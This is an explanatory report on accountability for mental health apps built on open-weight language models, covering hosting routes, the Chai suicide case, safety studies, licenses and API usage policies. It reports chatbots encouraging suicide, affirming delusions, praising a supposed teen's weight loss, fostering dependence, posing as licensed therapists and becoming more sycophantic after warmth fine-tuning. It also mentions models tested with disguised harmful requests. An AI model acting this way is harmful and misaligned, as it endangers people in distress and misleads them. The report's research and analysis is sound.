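# Who is accountable when open-weight models power mental health applications

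## How does an open-weight model end up inside a mental health app?

Many mental health apps now use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, to hold conversations with people who feel anxious, low or alone. Training a capable model from scratch costs millions of dollars, so most app makers start with one that another company has trained. They can pay per message to use a model on another company's servers, or they can download a model and run it themselves. Developers such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek publish models that anyone can download. If the app then harms someone, responsibility could fall on the developer that trained the model, the firm that altered and sold the model, or one of several companies in between. US and European law divide that responsibility differently.

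Surveys suggest that a fifth to a quarter of Americans have turned to a chatbot for mental health help. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. About 19.2 percent, or 8.2 million people, had used an AI chatbot for mental health advice, and nearly two-thirds of those users had told nobody, according to KPRC Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults have sought mental health advice* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives the same proportion in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. For adults, Stanford HAI's 2025 comment to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites a Stanford survey in which 24 percent of a representative sample of 2,000 had used language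 models for mental health purposes. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports 22 percent of adults and 13 percent of under-18s. All these figures cover chatbots of every kind. Nobody seems to have counted the users of apps that run on a downloaded model, and those users often could not know that they were using one.

### Weights, prompts and guardrails

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the file of weights can run the model. A model is open-weight if its developer lets anyone download that file, whether under detailed license terms or none. Companies often call such models "open source", even when they don't release the training data. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes and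 fits on one large data-center chip. A model with 235 billion takes up about 470 gigabytes and needs several chips. A small firm can rent the chips for either model by the hour.

When an app maker uses a model through an API (application programming interface), the API provider keeps the weights on its own machines and charges a fee to process text from the app and send back a reply. Self-hosting means running a downloaded model on computers that the app maker owns or, more often, rents from a cloud company.

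Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. It can be cheap with a popular method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two thin tables of numbers, whose product it adds to a much larger table. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 17 million numbers, a typical LoRA trains about 131,000. In a more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then pushes the first model toward replies that the second model scores highly. The result depends heavily on what those people were told to reward or happened to like.

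An app maker can also steer a model without changing its weights. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the app maker places before every conversation ("You are a calm, supportive listener"). Users normally can't see it. A guardrail is a safety measure around the model. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of the mental health app Ash, describes one that uses a separate classifier to check everything the user types for signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm. The classifier has no access to what the conversational model is doing. When it confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and switches to a stricter mode for up to five turns of conversation.

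### One message, two routes

When a user writes about no longer coping, the phone encrypts the message and sends it to the app maker's server, which decrypts it. The app maker can then read the message and will usually store it, since the app needs the history to carry on the conversation. The app store that supplied the app does not receive the message.

The app maker's server then prepares the message for the model. If the server has a guardrail, this is the first point where it can hold the message back and show a crisis line instead. If the message goes through, the server combines it with the system prompt and the earlier conversation, because a language model keeps no memory between replies. Whoever runs the model therefore tends to receive the whole conversation, not only the latest message.

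In the API version, the app maker sends the bundle to the API provider, so a second company can read it. The provider can run its own classifiers on the text, refuse to answer, and keep a log for as long as the law and its contract with the app maker allow. It knows which customer sent the text, though usually not who the user is. It can also screen the reply before sending it back. If it sees a pattern it objects to, it can close the app maker's account, and the app can't reply to users until the app maker finds another model.

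In the self-hosted version, the bundle goes to another machine under the app maker's control. The model developer receives nothing: no text, no log, no sign that the app exists. A cloud host may own the hardware, and it can shut the account down, but cloud companies do not normally look inside what their customers run. Any filtering before or after the model is filtering that the app maker chose to install. (A small enough model can even run on the user's phone, in which case the message need not leave the device.)

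The reply then passes back through the app maker's server in both versions, which gives the app maker a last chance to check it.

Control over the model differs just as much. An API provider can correct a fault for all its customers at once, but it can also retire a model that an app maker has carefully tested. Downloaded weights stay the same until the app maker replaces them. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it. Stanford HAI points out that the model behind an API differs from the version in the provider's own chatbot, and that providers do not specify precisely how. An app maker that uses a well-known model through an API therefore cannot assume that it comes with the chatbot's protections.

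### Four kinds of product

The same model can power products that the law treats very differently. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions on almost anything. Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai offer a character to befriend or fall in love with. Wellness apps are marketed as help with stress, sleep or mood, without any claim to treat an illness. A fourth group is sold as treatment for a condition such as depression. Therabot, a research chatbot that Dartmouth researchers have put through a clinical trial, would belong in this group if anyone marketed it. According to GAO, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026.

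People ignore these labels. Character.AI is a companion app, yet its "Psychologist" character had drawn more than 91.1 million conversations by late 2025, according to a third-party website cited in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) notes that other characters on the service presented themselves as therapists and doctors. People also use general chatbots this way. For *A Conditional Companion*, Purohit and Heuer (2026) interviewed 20 people in the UK who live with mental health conditions and had used language models for support. They found the models helpful for everyday worries, intrusive thoughts or loneliness, but inadequate for trauma or suicidal thoughts. That distinction is sensible, but these people had experience of therapy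 and had thought about where to draw the line. An app maker cannot count on every user to do the same.

Stanford HAI describes a legal gray zone in which companies avoid regulation by marketing chatbots as "wellness" products or by adding a disclaimer that they do not give medical advice. It also says that any individual could build such a chatbot and offer it in an app store as an AI therapist.

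### Which apps run on open weights?

App makers rarely have to disclose which model they use. Stanford HAI mentions hundreds of mental health apps "with opaque model specifications". Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that much of what is known about people's interactions with companion chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. Nearly all of what is known about which models mental health apps use comes from company disclosures.

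The clearest current case is Ash, an app launched in July 2025 by the New York startup Slingshot AI. *Training Ash, Slingshot AI's foundation LLM for psychology*, a customer story by the company's cloud host, Nebius, draws on Slingshot's head of machine-learning infrastructure and refers to training "the large Qwen3-235B backbone". Qwen3 is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Ash mixes models of between 32 and 235 billion weights within a conversation. Slingshot's launch press release could easily give the impression that the company built its model from scratch. It described a "special-purpose foundation model for psychology" developed over 18 months, beginning with pre-training on a large set of behavioral health data.

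The two accounts can both be true, since a company can take a downloaded model and continue its pre-training on new text. Slingshot's text included transcripts, clinical interviews and case studies from behavioral health providers across the US, according to *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025). Slingshot then fine-tuned the model with clinicians and applied reinforcement learning. Nebius reports that clinical experts' judgments carry the most weight in that last stage, but that users' ratings and whether they return to the app also count. This is good evidence that Slingshot has trained on open weights, but weaker evidence about which model answers Ash users today. Slingshot has been consistent about the product's purpose. In slides on the FDA's website, it calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app" for daily struggles such as stress and relationships.

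Character.AI started with its own models and moved away from them. In August 2024 it announced that it saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs alongside our own" (reproduced in Willison, 2024). Third-party models are not necessarily open, but its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, later told Wired that the company now relied more than ever on open models such as DeepSeek and Meta's Llama, according to Futurism. Pinkston (2025), in *Character.AI Enhances Engagement with New Open-Source Models*, summarizes a company blog post about training such models further to make more engaging characters. Yet *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, published some months afterward, describes the model behind the "Psychologist" character as proprietary. Both descriptions could be accurate if the company privately fine-tuned a public model, but researchers who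 test an app through its chat window have little means of finding out.

Much smaller actors can do this too. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Compumacy offers an experimental model for clinical psychology and psychiatry, fine-tuned from the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 and meant to assist professionals. *Psychologist AI*, from an uploader called ouchni, is a conversational model made from Llama with LoRA, and its page gives commands for running it on one's own computer. The page also carries an automatic warning that its metadata, where uploaders usually state the license and the original model, is missing or empty. An app maker may therefore inherit a model from a fine-tuner it knows only by a username, though neither page shows that anyone has put the model into an app.

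### Chai

The best-known death connected with an open-weight chatbot involved Chai, an app that was not sold for mental health. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, anxious about climate change, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with a Chai chatbot called Eliza. According to his widow and chat logs she gave the newspaper, the chatbot had encouraged him. Vice's article on the case, archived as the AI Incident Database's *Report 2865*, notes that Chai's slogan was "Chat with AI bots" and that its characters included a "possessive girlfriend".

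Eliza ran on a descendant of GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, a non-profit research collective. The app's maker, Chai Research, had fine-tuned GPT-J repeatedly and applied reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its co-founder Thomas Rianlan told Vice that it would not be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because Chai itself had worked to make it "more emotional, fun and engaging". Companies seldom volunteer such admissions, and this one is a strong reason to look first at the app maker, though it does not settle whether EleutherAI could have released the model with more protection.

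Chai Research responded by adding a crisis message beneath risky conversations. Vice's reporters tested the app afterward and still got very harmful replies about suicide by asking for them directly. Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, Mathieu Michel, called the case "a serious precedent", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

Formal action came from campaigners outside government, who filed two complaints against Chai Research. Dewitte's *The risks of AI companion chatbots* describes one to the Belgian data protection authority and one to the consumer contact point of the federal economy ministry. In both, the campaigners argued that the company had no process for dealing with its app's risks to users. They chose Chai over its rivals because it let outside developers build chatbots and rewarded them for engagement, which in their view left part of the responsibility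 for safety to developers who had little reason to take it on. *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* (2023), the data protection filing, argued that the Belgian authority could act alone because the company had no establishment in the EU. Neither authority appears to have published a decision. In August 2025, 44 US attorneys general sent Chai and other chatbot companies a letter warning that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, as 404 Media reported in *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. The letter did not concern the Belgian case.

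*Companionship without privacy*, a legal analysis of companion apps, proposes how to divide responsibility under EU data protection law, which the authorities have not done publicly. Under its proposal, EleutherAI and Chai would each be independently responsible for developing the pre-trained model, and Chai would be jointly responsible with outside builders for the custom chatbots. Outside moderators would only be processing conversations on Chai's behalf. The analysis covers only personal data, which is one part of what went wrong.

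### The chain of parties

Chai's chain was longer than most because it included outside builders and moderators. A chain usually has the following roles, and one company often fills several of them.

| Party | What it does | Example | How it could stop the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the original model | EleutherAI, Alibaba | Closes the account if the app uses its API; with open weights, can at most sue over the license |
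| Fine-tuner | Retrains the model for a purpose | Compumacy, Chai Research | Has no means once others hold copies |
| Model-hosting site | Stores weights for download | Hugging Face | Removes the download; existing copies still work |
| Cloud host | Rents out computers | Nebius | Closes the account; the app maker can move |
| App maker | Builds and sells the product | Slingshot AI, Chai Research | Switches it off |
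| App store | Distributes the app | Apple, Google | Removes the listing; a web version can survive |
| Clinician or employer | Recommends the app or pays for it | A clinic, a staff wellbeing program | Withdraws it from its own patients or staff |
| User | Talks to it | | Deletes it |

In the AI industry, a "deployer" is usually the company that builds a model into a product, which here means the app maker. The EU's AI Act instead uses the word for a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority in professional life, such as a clinic that gives a chatbot to its patients. Under the Act, the firm that sells the chatbot under its own name is the system's "provider". Other laws use other names for roughly the same firm: "manufacturer" in FDA rules, "operator" in California's companion chatbot law, and often "controller" in EU data protection law. "App maker" is vaguer than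 any of these terms, so it is safer to use when comparing the laws.

### A fictional example: Fernlight

A hypothetical app makes the differences between these laws easier to see. Four people in the United States start a company with little money, no clinician and hardly any insurance. They download a free open-weight model under a permissive license, fine-tune it on a few thousand sample conversations to make it sound warmer, and run it on rented servers. They name the app Fernlight and sell subscriptions through the big app stores to adults in the US and the EU, marketing it as "stress support". The listing mentions no illness, and the terms of service say that Fernlight is not therapy. The only guardrail is a list of keywords that brings up a crisis line number. Some subscribers talk only about a bad week at work, while others talk about depression, either from the start or later on.

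A hypothetical app could have the same founders, listing, price and warm tone as Fernlight, and rent its model through an API instead. Subscribers could not tell the two apart. But the API provider would have a contract with the founders and could shut off their access, while the developer of Fernlight's open-weight model has never heard of them.

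## What goes wrong in these apps, and who could have prevented it?

Fernlight and its API twin could fail their users in the same ways. Researchers have documented five failures: chatbots miss signs of a crisis, agree with delusions, show stigma toward people with certain illnesses, encourage dependence, and claim to be therapists. The app maker could usually have done most to prevent the harm, because it decides what happens after a user writes something alarming. Stigma and agreement with delusions are exceptions, because both already exist in the models that developers release. Whoever fine-tunes a model can also make it more likely to agree with delusions.

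### Missed crises

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models respond to suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. The team, which included a psychiatrist, wrote two messages for each symptom. In one message, a person who has just lost a job asks a factual question that is obviously relevant to suicide. The team counted a reply that simply answered the question as inappropriate. They sent the messages, both on their own and partway through transcripts of real therapy, to GPT-4o and several of Meta's Llama models.

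The test conditions were favorable because every model had a system prompt that summarized clinical guidelines. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models still replied appropriately less than 80 percent of the time overall, compared with 93 percent for 16 human therapists. On the messages about suicide, the models replied appropriately about 80 percent of the time.

Five publicly available therapy bots did worse, responding appropriately only about half the time. Noni, the bot on the therapy platform 7 Cups, came last at about 40 percent. Each bot was tested on only ten messages, so the ranking means little, but as a group they did significantly worse than GPT-4o and the smallest Llama 3.1 model. The researchers had no control over the bots' system prompts. Their own prompt had greatly improved the bare models' replies, so an app maker can probably prevent many bad replies by writing better instructions.

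In real conversations, the signs of a crisis often build up over many messages. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, tested five apps for its report *AI Mental Health Apps*. Between January and April 2026, researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 in more than 3,100 exchanges, and Stanford psychiatrists reviewed the transcripts. The nonprofit judged Wysa, a consumer app, an unacceptable risk. Wysa has 6 million users and accepts teenagers from the age of 13. It missed a series of signs that together pointed clearly to an eating disorder, and it congratulated the supposed teenager on losing weight.

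When Wysa did recognize a statement about suicide or self-harm, it offered the option "You misunderstood". A tester who chose it could move on to another topic without further questions. The app also had one tester write a safety plan and then could not find it later the same day. Wysa's maker could fix both faults with ordinary software, whatever language model the app uses.

Two apps that schools provide to their students, Alongside and Sonar, did far better. When the researchers simulated a crisis, a staff member called the child's guardian within 15 minutes. Common Sense Media concludes that the makers' choices, not the underlying models, explain the difference in ratings. Its tests only partly support this conclusion, because it did not compare the models. At Sonar, a human coach also sends every message and the AI only makes suggestions, so the app's good rating is little evidence about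 chatbots. But the tests do show how much an app maker can achieve by having staff ready to call a guardian. Staff can respond only to what reaches them, though, and Alongside's system labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None".

A better model would also help, and the model developer is best able to build one. Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, retrained one of Google's smaller Gemini models on simulated psychiatric interviews and tested it on 256 cases they had designed to provoke unsafe behavior. The original model underestimated the urgency of an acute risk in 30.5 percent of cases, and the retrained model did so in 12.9 percent. Many of the remaining errors were omissions, such as not asking the question that would have uncovered a hidden crisis. Filters that check replies for harmful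 text can't catch these omissions, so an app maker can't fully make up for a weak model by adding filters.

### Agreement with delusions

The models in Moore and colleagues' tests did worst on delusions. GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model replied appropriately only about 45 percent of the time. When one message came from a person who believed they were dead, none of the models told the person that they were alive. The system prompt explicitly warned against going along with delusions, so an app maker that had written careful instructions would still have had this problem, and the model developer was best placed to act in this case.

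Wysa missed a possible early sign of psychosis. When a Common Sense Media tester told the app about being able to see the future, it called this "a fantastic source of inspiration and creativity".

Fine-tuning can increase a model's tendency to agree. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained GPT-4o and four open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion weights to sound warmer. They used real chatbot conversations, rewriting the replies to sound more empathetic while keeping the same content. Then they asked the original and warm versions factual and medical questions with known answers.

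The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of answers wrong, depending on the model and the type of question. The warm versions made errors 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, but the averages reach that range only in those two cases.

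The warmth probably caused most of the damage, rather than fine-tuning in general. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Asking for warmth in a system prompt had an effect similar to warmth training, but weaker and less consistent. The questions covered trivia and medical facts and none involved a clinical delusion, so applying the results to psychosis takes some extrapolation. Still, a model that more readily accepts a sad user's false belief about medicine seems a poor choice for someone who is losing touch with reality.

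This is almost exactly what Fernlight's founders did with their few thousand sample conversations. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), the preprint of the same study, reports a training set of 1,617 conversations. The fine-tuner was best placed to prevent this added risk, and at Fernlight the fine-tuner and the app maker are the same four people.

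### Safety tests and altered models

The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a company that checked only for refusals would have found nothing wrong. Other kinds of fine-tuning can weaken refusals, according to earlier research that Ibrahim and colleagues cite. A developer's safety tests cover the model it released and may not reflect how the altered model inside an app behaves. The preprint similarly describes regulation as focused largely on testing before release and poorly suited to changes that other companies make later.

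Schmidgall and colleagues showed with Gemini that retraining does not always make a model less safe. But they employed 32 psychiatrists to play patients and another 15 to grade the transcripts, while Fernlight's founders have no clinician. Anyone who retrains a model should retest it. With open weights, nobody else can, because the developer never sees the altered version.

API customers can cause the same damage. The researchers made GPT-4o warmer through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and it too became less accurate. But OpenAI hosts the altered model and can monitor how people use it.

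### Stigma

Moore and colleagues borrowed their test of stigma from a long-running survey of the American public. They gave each model 72 short descriptions of people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary troubles, and asked questions such as whether it would be willing to work closely with the person or live next door. GPT-4o gave stigmatizing answers 38 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights. Most models showed more stigma toward people with schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward those with depression, and none showed any toward people with ordinary troubles.

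Survey questions about neighbors don't apply to a chatbot, and the researchers acknowledge that its answers may not predict how it will treat a user with schizophrenia. But the models showed stigma even though the researchers had again told them how a good therapist behaves, including not to stigmatize. The stigma comes from training, so the developer has the best chance of removing it. An app maker can at least choose its model carefully. The Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion weights showed significantly less stigma than the one with 405 billion, and it costs less to run.

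### Dependence and false credentials

App makers have the most control over whether an app encourages dependence, and they often have a financial reason to encourage it. A subscription app earns money while people keep using it, even if they would be better off needing it less. Common Sense Media found streaks, badges and rewards in the consumer apps, and Wysa's replies consistently ended with a question that kept the conversation going. When a tester posing as a minor described ending a real relationship to be with Wysa, the app did not steer the tester back toward other people. By contrast, the app Alongside switches off its chat if a student sends more than 60 messages in three hours.

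People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance repeatedly, and the standard treatment involves withholding it. Common Sense Media argues that an app which offers reassurance at any hour could make the disorder worse the more a person uses it. This argument is based on how the treatment works, since the testers did not follow any patients over time. An app maker could still screen for the disorder when a user signs up.

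Fine-tuners share responsibility for dependence. Chai's co-founder said his company had worked to make its model more engaging, and Slingshot trains Ash partly on whether users come back. The original developer has much less influence, because it can train a model to encourage contact with friends and family but can't stop an app maker from adding badges.

False claims to be a therapist should be the easiest failure to prevent. When Moore and colleagues wrote their paper, a Character.AI bot named "Licensed CBT Therapist" had accumulated nearly 20 million chats. (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy, a common talking treatment.) No chatbot holds a license, and Character.AI could have used a short list of forbidden words to block that name when someone entered it. A chatbot can also claim to be a therapist in the middle of a conversation, and to prevent that the app maker needs a clear system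 prompt and some testing. Wysa, despite its faults, answered truthfully when testers asked whether it was real.

Moore and colleagues note that using a model as a therapist arguably breaks the rules that model developers set for their customers. They add that companies rarely enforce those rules, because they could lose users by doing so.

### Do open models do worse?

Neither of the side-by-side tests here shows that open models do worse than closed models of the same size and date, and neither was designed to test this. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so it is hard to match them fairly with open ones. In Moore and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models gave unsafe replies at about the same rate. GPT-4o showed less stigma than the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models, but was not significantly better than the middle-sized one. The much older Llama 2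 gave unsafe replies far more often than any of them.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested twelve newer models in *TRUSTMH-BENCH*. Four were closed, two were large general-purpose open models, and six were open models that other groups had adapted for medicine or mental health. Three of the tests concern crises. In the first, the models sorted messages into crisis categories, including suicidal thoughts. In the second, they judged suicide risk from Reddit posts. The table gives F1 scores for both tests. F1 combines the share of real cases that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. In the third test, the models replied to people in crisis, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

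| Model | Type | Recognizing suicidal thoughts (F1) | Telling some suicide risk from none (F1) | Replies to people in crisis (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0.58 | 0.82 | 4.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 0.94 | 0.77 | 3.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.88 | 0.73 | 4.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Closed | 0.88 | 0.81 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | Open, general | 0.88 | 0.81 | 4.08 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open, general | 0.87 | 0.78 | 4.22 |
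| Meditron3-70B | Open, adapted | 0.91 | 0.73 | 3.69 |
| PsycoLLM | Open, adapted | 0.83 | 0.73 | 3.39 |
| MentalLLaMA | Open, adapted | 0.77 | 0.68 | 3.76 |
| SoulChat2 | Open, adapted | 0.77 | 0.59 | 3.41 |
| Simpsybot | Open, adapted | 0.67 | 0.48 | 3.53 |
| Meditron3-8B | Open, adapted | 0.65 | 0.53 | 3.49 |

The two large open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, fall within the range of the closed ones on all three tests. GPT-5.1 has an unusually low score in the first column, but a model can lose points there by choosing a different crisis category, which is less serious than missing the crisis entirely. DeepSeek's one clear weakness was in handling harmful requests that the researchers had disguised to get past its training. It refused only 75 percent of them, while Qwen3 refused 88 percent and GPT-5.1 refused nearly 99 percent.

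The adapted models mostly did worse, even though their makers had trained them for this kind of work. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning did not help, but they did not test the same models before fine-tuning. SoulChat2, for example, started from a Llama model with only 8 billion weights, and the unaltered Llama might have scored just as badly. Size matters, since the larger Meditron3 beat the smaller one on all three tests.

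So the greater danger with open weights may be that a company with little money can deploy a small, old or badly adapted model for people in distress. API providers sell small models too, but they choose which ones to offer and eventually withdraw the old ones.

### Open models as crisis detectors

An app maker that runs its own model can also run its own crisis detector, and the same results give some idea of how well an open model would detect crises. Qwen3 scored 0.88 for recognizing suicidal thoughts. If its misses and false alarms were equally common, it would miss about one suicidal message in eight. It was much worse at judging how serious the risk was, scoring 0.48 when placing Reddit posts on a five-level scale. The best model of any kind, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 0.57. A classifier trained only to detect suicidal statements might do better or worse than Qwen3, which is a general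 model.

Real use is harder than these tests. Suicidal messages make up a much smaller share of an app's traffic than of a test set, so a detector will raise more false alarms for each real case. People in distress may also make more typing errors. When the researchers added typing errors and other noise to posts about mental illness, every model became less accurate at identifying the disorder.

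The app maker decides how to handle these errors. It can set the detector to raise more alarms and accept the false ones, have it read the whole conversation instead of one message, and pay someone to follow up. Fernlight does none of this, and its keyword list would miss anyone who describes suicidal thoughts in words the founders did not expect.

### Therabot

Therabot, the Dartmouth research chatbot, shows that a careful team can build something useful on open weights. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the project, told CrisisTalk that its clinical trial used Falcon and Llama 2, which anyone could download. But in August 2026 his colleague Michael Heinz told the Valley News that the team had trained its own model from scratch and ran it on servers that the university controls. Heinz may have meant a later version or the training data, since the team did create its own conversations between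 therapists and patients that followed cognitive behavioral therapy.

The researchers recruited 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, according to a summary by Dartmouth's Center for Technology and Behavioral Health. They randomly gave 106 people access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. For the first four weeks the app prompted people to use it every day, and for the next four weeks they could use it if they wanted to. Those who used it sent an average of 260 messages.

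Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51 percent among Therabot users with depression and 31 percent among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19 percent in the eating disorder group. These figures overstate Therabot's effect because people on the waiting list also improved. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, gives both groups' results on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire with a maximum score of 27. After four weeks, scores had fallen by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points, a difference of 3.7 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations of the changes in people's scores. That is a worthwhile benefit, but people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as Therabot's users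 did.

Comparing an app with a waiting list also can't show what in the app helped. People may feel better because they write about their problems every day, or because they expect to improve. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or a control group that only filled in questionnaires. Depression scores fell more with either chatbot than in the control group, but the therapy chatbot did not do significantly better than ChatGPT. A trial of that size could easily miss a modest difference. Even so, the special training in products like Therabot may matter less for ordinary low mood than their makers hope. It may matter more for safety, which is harder to measure in a small trial.

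Therabot's users also had protection that few apps provide. Moore and colleagues point out that the trial excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, that a second model checked whether users were in crisis, and that clinicians reviewed every message Therabot sent. If the app detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff still stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. When the results came out, Heinz warned that no generative AI was ready to operate unsupervised in mental health.

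The trial therefore tested a chatbot together with the people watching it. Fernlight could download the same Llama 2, but it would not get the training conversations, the screening, the second model or the clinicians. If it had 10,000 subscribers who needed help as often as the people in the trial did, its four employees would have to step in about 1,400 times over a similar period. Many of Fernlight's subscribers would be healthier than the trial's participants, but nobody would have screened out those in the most danger.

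## What control does an API provider have that an open-weight developer lacks?

No supplier requires Fernlight's founders to add safeguards like Therabot's. If they had rented a model through an API, they would have had to accept the provider's rules, and the provider could have closed their account for breaking them. An open-weight developer can put rules in its license, but it can't see whether anyone follows them. But providers seem to use their powers less than they could. In two well-documented cases, OpenAI cut off a chatbot maker after the product had received publicity.

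### Rules for API customers

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict mental health products. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, customers may not build or offer tools that give people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also may not imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials, so a bot named "Licensed CBT Therapist" would break the rules. In October 2025 the ban covered the "provision" of such advice, according to *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson. The current wording applies more clearly to app makers. But OpenAI does not define "appropriate involvement", and an app maker could argue that having a psychologist help write the system prompt is enough.

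Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is stricter. It counts "assessing, diagnosing, or treating a mental health condition" as a high-risk use. A qualified person with the authority to change such advice must review it before it reaches the individual. Hardly any live chatbot could comply, because a clinician would have to approve replies while the user waited. Sonar, the school app in which a human coach sends every message, comes closest to complying. Anthropic exempts "wellness content, such as education on sleep, stress, nutrition, or exercise".

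Fernlight's API twin sells "stress support", so its founders would presumably claim the exemption. General tips about stress would qualify. But if a subscriber describes weeks of hopelessness and asks whether this is depression, a direct answer would interpret their symptoms, which Anthropic treats as medical advice. A conversation that starts out exempt can therefore become subject to the rule, and Anthropic would have to examine the conversation to know whether it had.

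Other providers ask for less. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five companies' terms from November 2025. Only DeepSeek's had no specific requirements for high-stakes uses, although they called for professionals to be involved in professional advice. xAI's terms did not specifically mention content that promotes suicide or self-harm. An app maker that finds one provider's rules inconvenient can switch to another.

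Davidson and colleagues also point to a tension in the providers' conduct. OpenAI's service terms stated that its services were not for diagnosing or treating any health condition, yet it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare the same month. A company may reasonably trust its own safeguards more than another developer's, but it also now earns money from health products, which gives it a reason to interpret its restrictions loosely.

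### Licenses for open weights

The licenses on popular open-weight models range from a list of forbidden uses to almost nothing.

| Model family | License | Rules about health | What an app maker must tell users if it runs the model on its own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Meta's own, with an acceptable use policy | No "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", including health professions; no promotion of self-harm | "Built with Llama", on a website, in the app or in its documentation; any known dangers of the system |
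| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Apache 2.0 | None | Nothing |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | MIT | None | Nothing |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licenses that mainly require anyone who passes on a copy to keep the copyright notices. They also disclaim warranties and liability. Under Apache 2.0, whoever takes the software is "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" it. That disclaimer binds Fernlight, which accepted the license, but probably not Fernlight's subscribers, who never saw it.

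A company that uses a DeepSeek model through DeepSeek's API must follow DeepSeek's terms of service. If it downloads the weights instead, DeepSeek imposes no rules about health on how it uses them.

Fernlight's founders chose a permissive license, so they are in the same position. If they had chosen Llama 3.1 and then presented the app as a licensed therapist, Meta could have terminated their license, and they would have had to delete the model and stop using it. If they refused, Meta could have sued them for breach of contract or copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a US appeals court held that breaking the conditions of a free software license can infringe copyright. It is unsettled whether that reasoning applies to model weights, because US copyright protects human authorship and a training process produces the weights.

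A harmed subscriber would gain little from any of this. Normally only Meta could enforce the license, and it would first have to learn of the breach, largely through reports from outsiders. A subscriber is not a party to the license, so to enforce it they would have to persuade a court that it was meant to benefit people like them. Damages would go to Meta, which would struggle to show a loss on a model it gave away. The subscriber's lawyer might still cite the breach as evidence that the founders ignored a known danger.

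Users can't normally enforce OpenAI's policies either, but OpenAI can stop an app without going to court by no longer answering the app's requests.

### Account checks and monitoring

Until October 2022, OpenAI required developers to get approval before launching an app, according to the changelog of its usage policies. The next month it stopped requiring them to register their apps and said it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Since November 2026 it has required services that resell direct access to its models to get advance approval, but not apps that only use a model for their features. Fernlight's API twin could therefore launch without OpenAI reviewing it first.

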